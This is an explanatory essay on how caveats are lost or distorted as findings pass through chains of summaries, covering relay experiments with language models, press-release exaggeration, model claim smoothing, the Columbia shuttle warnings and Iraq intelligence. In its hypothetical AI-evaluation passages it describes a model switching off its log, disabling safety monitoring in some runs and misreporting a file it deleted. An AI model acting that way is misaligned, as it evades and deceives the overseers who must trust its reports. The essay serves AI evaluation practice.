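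The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look. By the researchers' stricter definition, the model was uncertain about 79% of the questions. If they used that definition here, a program that called every answer uncertain would have done as well as one that read the descriptions. The ranking scores don't have this weakness. The experiment tested only whether a program could detect the doubt, not whether a decision-maker would have acted on it or whether the description would have been preserved in a second handoff.

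### Summarising the record or the last summary

People who follow a problem for months often keep a running summary and write each update by revising the previous one. Yibo Liu measured the harm this habit does in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a countdown and the other finishes the job. A player who doesn't know the rules almost never wins. Yet the rules of every game fit into 300 characters, and models that read such a statement averaged at least 4.6 out of 5.

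Liu had a single model play a game eight times, remembering everything, and compared it with a chain of eight copies that each played once. Each player in the chain left the next one a note of up to 300 characters, based on the note it had received and its own attempt. All six models Liu tested learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth player did about as well as the single player had on its fourth attempt, and for the other two the chain was further behind.

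The chain differs from the single player in three ways: the player changes, somebody has to compress the experience into a short note, and this compression happens again at every link. Liu added two kinds of chain to separate these differences. In one, each new player received the complete record of all earlier attempts, so the player changed but nobody compressed anything. In the other, players received only a 300-character note, but whoever wrote it could read the complete record, so the evidence in each note had been compressed only once.

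Here are the average scores out of 5 over the last four attempts, for the ten games in which each model's chain had fallen furthest behind:

| Model | Note based on the last note | Note based on the full record | Full record, no note | One player with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

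Changing the player did not clearly lower scores for any of the three models, and Astra's fresh players did slightly better than the one with memory. A single compression lowered scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and repeated compression lowered them further for Astra and Sol. Writing each note from the full record, at the same length, recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol. Terra, the weakest of the three, recovered only 40%, perhaps because it was worse at summarising a long record.

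These recovery figures are probably too high. Liu picked the games with the largest losses, and some of those chains must have done badly by chance, so a new set of chains would have done somewhat better anyway. Sol's results avoid this problem because they cover all 56 games, and in them writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

Sol's notes suggest that the record helps so much because notes preserve rules already found but can lose the details needed to find others. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, but the next note supplied a missing rule only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only when a player compares several attempts. A player who has seen only one doesn't know which odd detail to write down, so that detail is lost at the handoff. In games that Sol could work out within two attempts, the chain lost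 almost nothing.

Instructions to the writer did not solve this. On its ten worst games, Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. A longer note did help. With 1,500 characters, Sol scored 3.83, which Liu attributes to having room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Telling a writer to copy a message exactly can preserve what is already in it, as it did in Zeng's chains, but no instruction can make a writer include something whose importance nobody has recognised yet.

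AI companies could face this problem when they test a system over several months. Suppose that one month's evaluators see a model switch off its log twice, and mention it in their notes but leave it out of the summary as a glitch. The next month, different evaluators see the model misreport a file it deleted, and they leave that out too. Each omission is reasonable, but somebody who writes the next summary by revising the last one cannot see the possible pattern of concealment in the two sets of notes. Liu's results suggest keeping the notes and returning to them for every new summary, even if the summary has to stay at one page.

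The gain for a real summary is harder to estimate. In Liu's games, the correct rules exist before anyone starts, and a player's next score shows whether the note contained what mattered. Readers of a risk report may not learn for years, if ever, which detail was important. The models also had nothing to gain from making the game sound easier than it was, while a team lead with a release date might gain from making a risk sound smaller. Access to the full record would not stop a writer from deliberately leaving something out.

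Liu also did not measure whether the notes became more alarming or more reassuring. Judging by Jagiello and Hills's chains, a writer who has picked up a slant from the last summary may not correct it by reading the full record.

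## Summaries of science checked against the original papers

Health research reaches the public through a chain of real documents, and the original is public. Scientists publish a paper, their university summarises it in a press release, and journalists write news stories from the release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared the three to find where exaggeration enters. They collected 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 stories in the national press. This is not a strict relay chain, because journalists can also read the paper, though many have little time to do so.

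Coders rated each document on three scales and called a release or story exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper. The first scale measured advice, from none to direct instructions to the reader. The second measured how strongly a document claimed causation from a correlational study, which observes people without intervening and so can rarely establish causes. Saying that wine is "associated with" cancer scored lower than saying it "might increase" the risk, and saying that it increases the risk scored highest. The third scale recorded whether a document presented a study of animals or cells as though it applied to people.

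For causal claims, the coders looked at the paper's whole abstract and discussion, but only at the headline and first two sentences of the release or story. A qualification later in a story therefore didn't offset a strong opening.

Members of the same team repeated the analysis twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 press releases from eight leading journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covered 348 later releases from the original 20 universities.

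| Exaggeration | Releases from | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that did so after an exaggerated release | Stories that did so after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
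| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

### Where the exaggeration enters

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases. Based on the 2011 university rates and the number of stories in each group, about 71% of the stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a release that already had one. The figure is about 76% for advice and 86% for animal research.

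Journalists also toned some releases down. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 19% of the resulting stories did not, which nearly offset the exaggeration journalists added when covering other releases. Among university releases from 2011 that got any coverage, 36% exaggerated a causal claim, compared with 39% of the stories. For advice, the share fell from 43% to 36%, and for animal research it rose from 40% to 47%. The releases changed the papers' message a good deal and the stories mostly passed that change on, so this is not drift in the strict sense. However, the comparison shows only whether a story went beyond the paper, so it would miss a story that exaggerated much more than the release did.

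Exaggeration in press releases is correlated with exaggeration in news stories, but the releases may not cause it. Press officers and journalists might independently exaggerate the same findings. Sumner and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the correlation, because stories also share quotations and details with the releases, and other research shows that releases are the main source of science news.

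Scientists share the blame with press officers, because they usually help to draft university releases and approve them before publication. Their approval did not prevent a third of releases from exaggerating, even though they knew the evidence best. Journals involve authors less, yet their releases exaggerated less often. This doesn't show that authors make releases worse, because the reason may be that leading journals compete less for attention than universities do. But an AI company should not assume that an evaluator's approval means a summary is accurate.

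The scientists' involvement also complicates the measure, because they may sincerely believe that their results justify a stronger claim than the paper makes. Sumner and colleagues accept that some papers may be too cautious, but in a preliminary survey a surprising number of scientists said that their own press releases had exaggerated. The papers may exaggerate too, in which case the coders' baseline was too high and the true rates of exaggeration are higher.

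The results for advice are the least reliable. In the 2014–15 releases, the association between exaggerated advice in the release and in the story disappeared, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggeration was the cause. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist responsibly added that readers shouldn't eat too much of it, the coders would have to count this as exaggerated advice unless the paper mentioned it too.

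The findings on causal claims are more robust. In another experiment, readers did not consistently distinguish "linked to" from "might increase". When researchers removed such distinctions from the scale for rating causal claims, they found less exaggeration but the same association between press releases and news.

Some of what looked like hype in press releases about animal research may have been an attempt to avoid attention. Some researchers and press officers said they had left out the animals so as not to identify the laboratories that kept them. By 2014, most of the universities had committed to mentioning animals, which probably explains much of the fall from 36% to 21%.

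### Do caveats cost coverage?

Only about 15% of press releases that gave explicit advice included a caveat about that advice, and only 14% of those on correlational studies included a caveat about the causal claim. In the combined data from universities and journals, releases with a caveat about causes were more likely to make the news than those without one (63% against 47%), although press officers and scientists may worry that journalists will ignore a cautious release. Releases with a caveat about advice were less likely to make the news (48% against 56%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

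When a press release had a caveat about causation, 46% of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10% when the release had none. More than half of the stories based on releases with a caveat therefore lost it in a single step.

None of the three British studies found that exaggeration significantly increased news coverage. But a Dutch study of 129 press releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

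Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran an experiment on cautious wording in press releases. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. For a random selection, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. For another, overlapping random selection, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. For the control group, they suggested a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices were free to refuse the suggestions.

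The suggestions didn't noticeably reduce coverage. Of the releases assigned an explicit statement about causes, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of the others. The figure was 55% whether or not a release was assigned better-matched wording. The experiment could have missed a small drop in coverage.

The effect on the news was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. Statements about causes appeared in 15% and 10% of stories respectively, which was not significant. The effect was small partly because many releases in the control group were already cautious and press offices rejected many of the suggestions.

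Adams and colleagues also compared stories by what the published release contained. When the release had a statement about causes, 20% of stories had one too, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not. This comparison is not randomised, and the offices that chose to include a statement may differ in other ways. But the randomised results are roughly consistent with it. The suggestions raised the share of releases with a statement by 23 percentage points, from 17% to 40%, and the share of stories with one rose by 5 points, about a fifth as much.

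Press offices were also becoming more cautious on their own. Fewer than 10% of their releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015 had an explicit caveat about causation, compared with over 30% of the drafts they sent in for the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in overstated causal claims after the 2014 study. Offices that volunteered for the trial may have been unusually willing to change, but their example suggests that habits at the first link in the chain can change.

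### Broader conclusions from language models

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models also overstate papers when summarizing them only once. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They called a conclusion broad if it recommended an action, stated a past result in the present tense, or was a *generic*, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it applies to.

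In the invented chain of AI risk reports, the regulator's analyst wrote a generic statement, "The company's model disables safety monitoring", which left out that this happened in 3% of runs. In a real example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the time period and the comparison with a placebo.

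Here is how often the conclusions were broad for 100 medical abstracts, with a simple request for a summary and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the last three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the excess over the original abstracts (46 minus 20 for DeepSeek, and 93 minus 20 for LLaMA). Peters and Chin-Yee also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than most of its rivals, but when given the simple request, it still broadened 22 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed only 2.

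Across the models, telling them to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, for unknown reasons. Zeng's instruction to copy names, numbers and codes exactly had helped a small model preserve facts, so it may be better to tell a model what to keep than to ask for accuracy in general. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, although a similar setting had made changes in certainty worse in the study by Belem and colleagues.

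Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts who summarise medical papers for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the papers, but the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The difference in how often they drew broad conclusions is smaller than this ratio of odds. If the experts had done so in 40% of summaries, for example, the models would have done so in 76%, less than twice as often.

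The experts were also a demanding comparison, because they were specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office might have done no better than the models. The study's own publicity also misreported it. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* described broader conclusions as "inaccurate" ones, and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* included Llama in the comparison with experts, although the study had left it out of that comparison.

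Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported each broad conclusion, so some may have been justified. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly notes that confident language alone does not show that a claim is overstated. But someone who asks for a summary needs to know what the report concluded, even if a stronger conclusion would have been defensible.

Overgeneralising can make a risk report more alarming or more reassuring. A report becomes more alarming if "the model switched off its log in six runs" is shortened to "the model switches off its log". Turning "it never touched the log when told not to" into "the model follows instructions" would make it more reassuring. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of model-written summaries of clinical trials and found that they tended to present results favourably.

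Readers may broaden a claim even if nobody changes its wording. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed one-sentence findings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Laypeople judged generics (claims that don't specify how many people or cases they cover) to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist who writes that a drug "reduces" a risk may therefore mean something narrower than the reader understands.

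### Tests of newer models

The 2025 scores are for models that companies have since replaced. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems on the different task of writing research reports from many sources. They call a claim *smoothed* if the cited documents support only a weaker or narrower version of it. For each main conclusion, one program searched the documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

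The researchers treat a conclusion that scores 3 or higher as materially misleading. On the largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were rare except for Gemini, which received them on 35% of its conclusions. The Claude models were among the most faithful in 2025 but did worse than the GPT models here. The 2025 tasks were too different from these to show that either company's models changed, but the 2025 ranking is no longer a sound basis for choosing a model.

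The absolute rates may be too high, because a person who checked a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. Two human judges also disagreed with each other fairly often, though usually by one point.

One cause of smoothing is that the systems often cited documents they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on extracts from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. This is the share of conclusions that still scored 3 or more:

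| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the smoothing, but it also made the reports 30% to 40% longer, which is too much for a one-page briefing.

A model can misjudge even a single paper if it reads only part of it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged the main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. An abstract is already a summary, so a model that summarizes a paper from its abstract alone is adding a second round of summarizing.

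Asking a model whether a summary is fair may not catch these problems. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a study of models that turn papers into policy briefs, found that leading models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported. Searching specifically for contrary evidence looks more useful. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise reports using either all the cited documents or only the evidence that their two search programs had found. The reports improved at least as much with the evidence alone, which was only a tenth to a fifth as long.

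## The space shuttle Columbia: a warning that weakened on its way up

University press releases often made a finding sound stronger than the original paper did. But a warning can lose force as experts pass it along, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. This case is unusually easy to trace because the investigators published the slides, e-mails and meeting transcripts.

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2011) describes the piece as roughly 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam had made a hole in the heat shield on the front edge of the wing, which let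 in hot air that melted the structure inside.

Engineers from NASA and its contractors, including Boeing, had formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the strike. They reported to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. McCormack reported to the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, which could have acted to protect the crew. The engineers' warning therefore needed only two handovers to reach that team.

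### What the engineers knew

The cameras had no clear view of the impact, so the engineers didn't know which part of the heat shield the foam had hit. Tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon covered its front edge.

For the tiles, the engineers used Crater, a formula fitted to tests with small projectiles. With everything else held constant, it makes the depth of the damage proportional to

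(V − V*)^(2/3)

Here V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. The angle matters a great deal because foam that skims the surface has little speed into the tile. The engineers calculated that foam travelling at 700 feet per second would make a gouge 0.5 inches deep at an angle of 3.2 degrees and 1.6 inches deep at 5.2 degrees. At 10 degrees and a slightly higher speed, the calculated depth was 3.4 inches. The tiles in that area were 1.7 to 3.1 inches thick.

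These calculations come from the slides for the team's briefing, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003). In six of the nine cases in the main damage table, the predicted hole was deeper than the tile.

But nobody had tested Crater on anything this large. The test pieces measured up to 3 cubic inches, while the engineers estimated the foam at up to 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. The Board later estimated that it was 400 times as large. V* was 208 feet per second for the largest test pieces, but the engineers used 33 for the foam, a value that roughly reproduced the damage from one earlier strike. Doubling V* to 66 would have reduced the predicted depth from 3.4 inches to 2.5.

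The engineers concluded that the real damage would be less severe than Crater predicted, because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and ignored a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* reported soon after the accident that the engineers had "arbitrarily" dismissed the prediction. That seems too harsh, since they had reasons, but they had no evidence that those reasons held for such a large piece of foam.

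The engineers knew even less about the panels on the front edge of the wing. No one had tested foam against them, so the engineers used a formula based on ice. For an impact at 20 degrees, it predicted damage 0.28 inches deep, which is more than the panel's thickness of 0.233 inches. Two days before the slides, Ortiz, Green and colleagues (2003) had calculated in *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface* that foam could hit the front edge at up to 22 degrees. Parker and colleagues wrote that 21 degrees was not a problem because foam is softer than ice. This was probably the most serious technical mistake, because the foam had hit a panel. The engineers made it before anyone summarised their work, so changes made as the work was passed along explain only part of the failure.

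### Two hours on 24 January

The team briefed McCormack at 7:00 a.m., in a room so full that people lined the hallway. The engineers had already shortened the briefing, but it still took 40 minutes. An hour later, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides.

The briefing included four important caveats. Crater was far outside its tested range, nobody knew exactly where the foam had hit, one part of the analysis was unfinished, and there were no tests of foam on the panels. This is how the conclusion and the caveats fared:

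| Version | Conclusion | Caveats left |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | "safe return indicated even with significant tile damage" | 4 |
| McCormack's summary, after 8:00 | "we do not see any kind of safety of flight issue here yet" | 2 |
| Ham's restatement, moments later | "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission" | 0 |
| Engineering support log, 8:59 | "there appears to be no safety of flight issue" | 0 |
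| Official minutes of the meeting | No mention of the foam | 0 |

The engineers had therefore reached the same basic conclusion as the managers, but with much less certainty. As the Board describes it, their limited analysis "did not show" a danger to the flight. Engineers at the briefing thought management took this as proof that there was none. McCormack kept some of the difference with the word "yet", but it was lost when Ham restated the conclusion.

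McCormack passed on some of the uncertainties when he condensed the briefing, although the Board writes that they dropped out. According to the Board's own transcript, he told the meeting that one case was unfinished and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. Ham then asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. He heard how Ham had understood his message and could have objected, whereas people in a laboratory chain don't usually hear what the next person makes of theirs.

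The Board also overstated a point in its list of findings when it wrote that the briefings did not address damage to the panels. Both addressed it briefly. The engineers had a slide on it, and McCormack told the managers that he saw no issue if the foam had hit a panel. So the managers heard a reassurance about the part that failed, but did not hear that the reassurance was based on tests with ice.

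### Was the slide to blame?

The Board asked why the problem with Crater had not stood out, and drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. Tufte examined a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title referred to how the formula had performed in tests, but a reader might take it to mean that the tiles were probably safe. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. The slide arranged eleven short sentences in six levels of headings and bullet points, and the fact that the foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces came at the very bottom. Tufte noted that "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board.

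In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), posted on his website, Tufte blamed PowerPoint itself, calling it "inherently defective" for serious analysis. Several readers disagreed. Karl Keller replied that the same unclear sentences and poor logic would have done as much harm in a Word document. David Glover rewrote the slide as three bullet points, ending with "We don't know how much damage this could cause." Another reader, Will Judge, replied to Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), saying that most professionals write long, repetitive reports with conclusions that are hard to find.

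Glover's version is a good reply because it shows that a slide can state the problem clearly. The case against this slide is also weaker because the slide before it had "Significant Tile Damage" in its title, and the title of the slide after it said that damage was possible. Tufte may still be right that slides encourage vague writing. He later pointed out that a second expert group, which reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005, also judged slides inferior to technical reports.

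Cutting a long briefing down to a short talk, which Ham then restated, probably mattered more than the layout of one slide. McCormack had heard the engineers stress the uncertainties in person, and he gave his 8:00 summary without charts, so bad slides cannot account for what happened then.

### What the managers already believed

Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and all of them had returned safely. Managers had come to think of foam strikes as a maintenance problem that might delay the next launch while workers replaced tiles.

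An earlier change of wording may have helped weaken the warning. Two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same part of the tank came off and hit a booster rocket. At the next review, officials objected to the statement that foam loss had never been a "Safety of Flight" issue. They insisted on calling it an "accepted risk", to make clear that the danger was not zero. That caveat was lost by January, when, according to the Board, managers believed that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue.

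The managers reached their conclusion about Columbia before they had the analysis. On 17 January, the day after launch, they agreed that work on the strike could wait until after the holiday weekend. The evening before the briefing, a flight director e-mailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Another official told the Mission Management Team about this reassurance about 25 minutes before McCormack presented the analysis.

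Yet the managers had also received clear warnings. On 22 January Ham asked whether they could say that no foam from the tank could endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, replied "NO" and explained that foam damage could make part of the structure fail during re-entry. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom managers trusted, agreed that damage from a large enough piece could lead to a hole burning through the shuttle's skin, but he expected only minor damage this time. The managers accepted his judgement, although he was not an expert on the panels.

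A more faithful summary might therefore not have changed the decision. In the mathematical chains, people who strongly expect a particular answer move a message towards it, and these managers strongly expected foam to be harmless. Even after the accident, programme manager Ron Dittemore said it was "difficult for us to believe" that the foam had threatened the flight, Spaceflight Now reported.

### The photographs that no one took

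The engineers wanted military telescopes or satellites to photograph the wing, because the pictures could have settled much of the uncertainty. NASA staff made three requests. Bob Page, who led the group examining film of the launch, asked on 17 January. A contractor's manager phoned on 21 January on behalf of worried employees. The same day, the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his own engineering department, warning that without better pictures the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

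Two managers who received requests contacted the military, which began to look into it. Ham then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for photographs. None said yes, and she did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled its inquiry to the military 90 minutes after making it.

The team took this as a refusal of Rocha's request, although it was partly a response to the other inquiries. They also learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the photographs, which they could not do without better evidence of damage. They discussed adding a slide about the photographs to their briefing and decided against it. Their message therefore lost one of its most useful parts, a request for a specific action, before the first handover.

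Rocha wrote a stronger e-mail describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. Other engineers assumed someone else was dealing with it. *Timeline*, an engineer's record of the events, describes two colleagues who thought photographs made sense but left the matter to "folks higher up".

Photographs might not have saved the crew. NASA later judged that another shuttle, Atlantis, could perhaps have reached them if managers had confirmed serious damage before the seventh day of the flight. Managers cancelled the inquiry on the seventh day, so pictures taken then might have been too late. A prompt response to the request Page made on the second day would have left more time.

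### Passing on conclusions without the evidence

James March and Herbert Simon described a general version of this problem in *Organizations* (1958) and called it *uncertainty absorption*. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't check the reasoning and has to decide how much to trust the sender. An AI evaluator's "our tests did not show dangerous behaviour" could become "the model is not dangerous" in the same way.

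March and Simon also argued that organisations communicate most easily what fits their existing categories. At NASA, the important question was whether something was a "safety-of-flight issue", which lent itself to a yes or no answer. According to a second-hand account in an e-mail published by Spaceflight Now, analysts studying the heat damage considered the situation "survivable" but "marginal", a judgement that is hard to express as a yes or a no.

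Managers can't examine all the evidence on every problem, so some absorption is unavoidable. But McCormack could have said in a few seconds that nobody had tested Crater on anything near this size, so lack of time doesn't explain why he left that out while describing possible repairs.

### The arithmetic of a hierarchy

In the 1960s, the economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs considered how much information an organisation loses when officials at every level screen out part of what they hear. The losses compound as they did in the triclosan chains, so if each level passes on a share *k*, the share left after *n* levels is *k*ⁿ. In an example from Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), officials pass on half of what they receive, so after six screenings the person at the top gets (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the original information.

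| Share passed on each time | Left after 3 screenings | Left after 6 screenings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% |

A tall hierarchy can therefore lose a lot of information even if everybody is fairly careful, but the calculation assumes that each level passes on the same share. At NASA, a 40-minute briefing became a three-minute summary in one step, 7.5% of the original length. By that rough measure, McCormack's summary removed almost as much as four of Downs's screenings, which the number of levels alone would not have predicted.

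The calculation also assumes that each person chooses what to drop independently of the others. If three people each drop a random half of what they receive, an eighth of the information gets through. If all three would drop the same half, that half never gets through and the rest always does. Columbia was closer to the second case. With random choices, the conclusion would have had only a one-in-eight chance of getting through three screenings, but it survived every conversation while the caveats disappeared.

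Backup routes are also less useful when they share a filter. If a request has a one-in-eight chance of getting through and three people send it by independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (7/8)³, or 33%. At NASA, the three requests for photographs started separately, but Ham's decision stopped them all. Managers could bypass the hierarchy by speaking to Schomburg directly, but he told them what they already believed.

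The basic formula covers only how much information is lost. The signal changes only if alarming and reassuring statements have different chances of being passed on. Suppose a message contains equal numbers of each, and every level passes on 50% of the alarming statements and 70% of the reassuring ones. The signal falls from 0.50 to 0.42 after one level, 0.27 after three and 0.12 after six. Downs thought that officials tend to play down information that reflects badly on them, which could produce unequal rates like these.

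Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, worried that heat might damage the landing gear and ran simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. The Board found that he sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers, but the worst ones only to his managers and a few selected colleagues.

### Why this chain moved towards reassurance

The warning about Columbia weakened as people passed it up through NASA, whereas the volunteers who discussed triclosan made an alarming message more alarming. The two groups' different prior beliefs may explain this, and so may what they had at stake. The volunteers lost nothing by sounding worried. At NASA, an engineer who raised an alarm had to prove it, and members of the team told investigators that they feared ridicule. For managers, a serious foam problem could delay the next launch and the construction of the space station.

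Hierarchies don't always weaken warnings, however, as the intelligence on Iraq's weapons shows. Columbia was also selected for study because the shuttle was lost. Investigators probably wouldn't have reconstructed these conversations if the crew had come home safely, so we can't use the case to estimate how often organisations play down real dangers. It does show that two handovers can remove every important caveat, even among experts who have access to the original evidence and can ask each other questions.

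## Intelligence on Iraq's weapons: certainty that grew on its way up

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American and British analysts concluded, with caveats, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Losing the caveats made this conclusion more alarming, whereas at NASA it had weakened the warning, because the engineers had attached their caveats to a reassuring conclusion. The analysts' conclusion proved wrong when the Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

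Official inquiries later compared what leaders heard with the intelligence behind it. The main American reports are the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. In Britain, a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler published the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004).

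The easiest claim to trace is that Iraq made biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries and railway wagons. It came almost entirely from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

### From Munich to the United Nations

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he told his story to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, which shared it with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in spring 2000. By September 2001, the DIA had passed it to the CIA and other agencies in almost 100 reports.

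The BND would not let the Americans question him. He spoke English and Arabic, the Germans recorded his answers in German, and the DIA translated them back into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this had caused some misunderstandings. As the claim moved up, it became firmer:

| Date | Source of the statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Joint paper by US agencies | "We cannot confirm" production, but a single credible source suggests it |
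| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, and "multiple" sources report mobile facilities |
| February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell, to the UN | Other sources have "corroborated" an eyewitness account |

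A National Intelligence Estimate is the US agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. The 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

Some of this growing certainty was a response to new material, but nearly all of that material came from Curveball, who kept talking until 2001. By October 2002 readers could no longer see that the claim relied on one man, as they could in December 2000.

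### What each link knew about Curveball

The people handling the claim knew very different things about its source. The WMD Commission pieced together who knew what:

| Link | What people there knew or did |
|---|---|
| German intelligence | Found him difficult and could not verify his story, but officially stood by it |
| DIA | Did not try to check him, because it considered itself only a "conduit" |
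| CIA weapons analysts | Knew about his behaviour and about other services' doubts, but trusted his technical detail |
| Analysts at other agencies | Did not receive the CIA's information about his behaviour |
| CIA division dealing with Germany | Doubted him, but its chief did not realise how much depended on him |
| CIA director and deputy director | Deny that anyone warned them he might be a fabricator |
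| Colin Powell | Heard none of the doubts |

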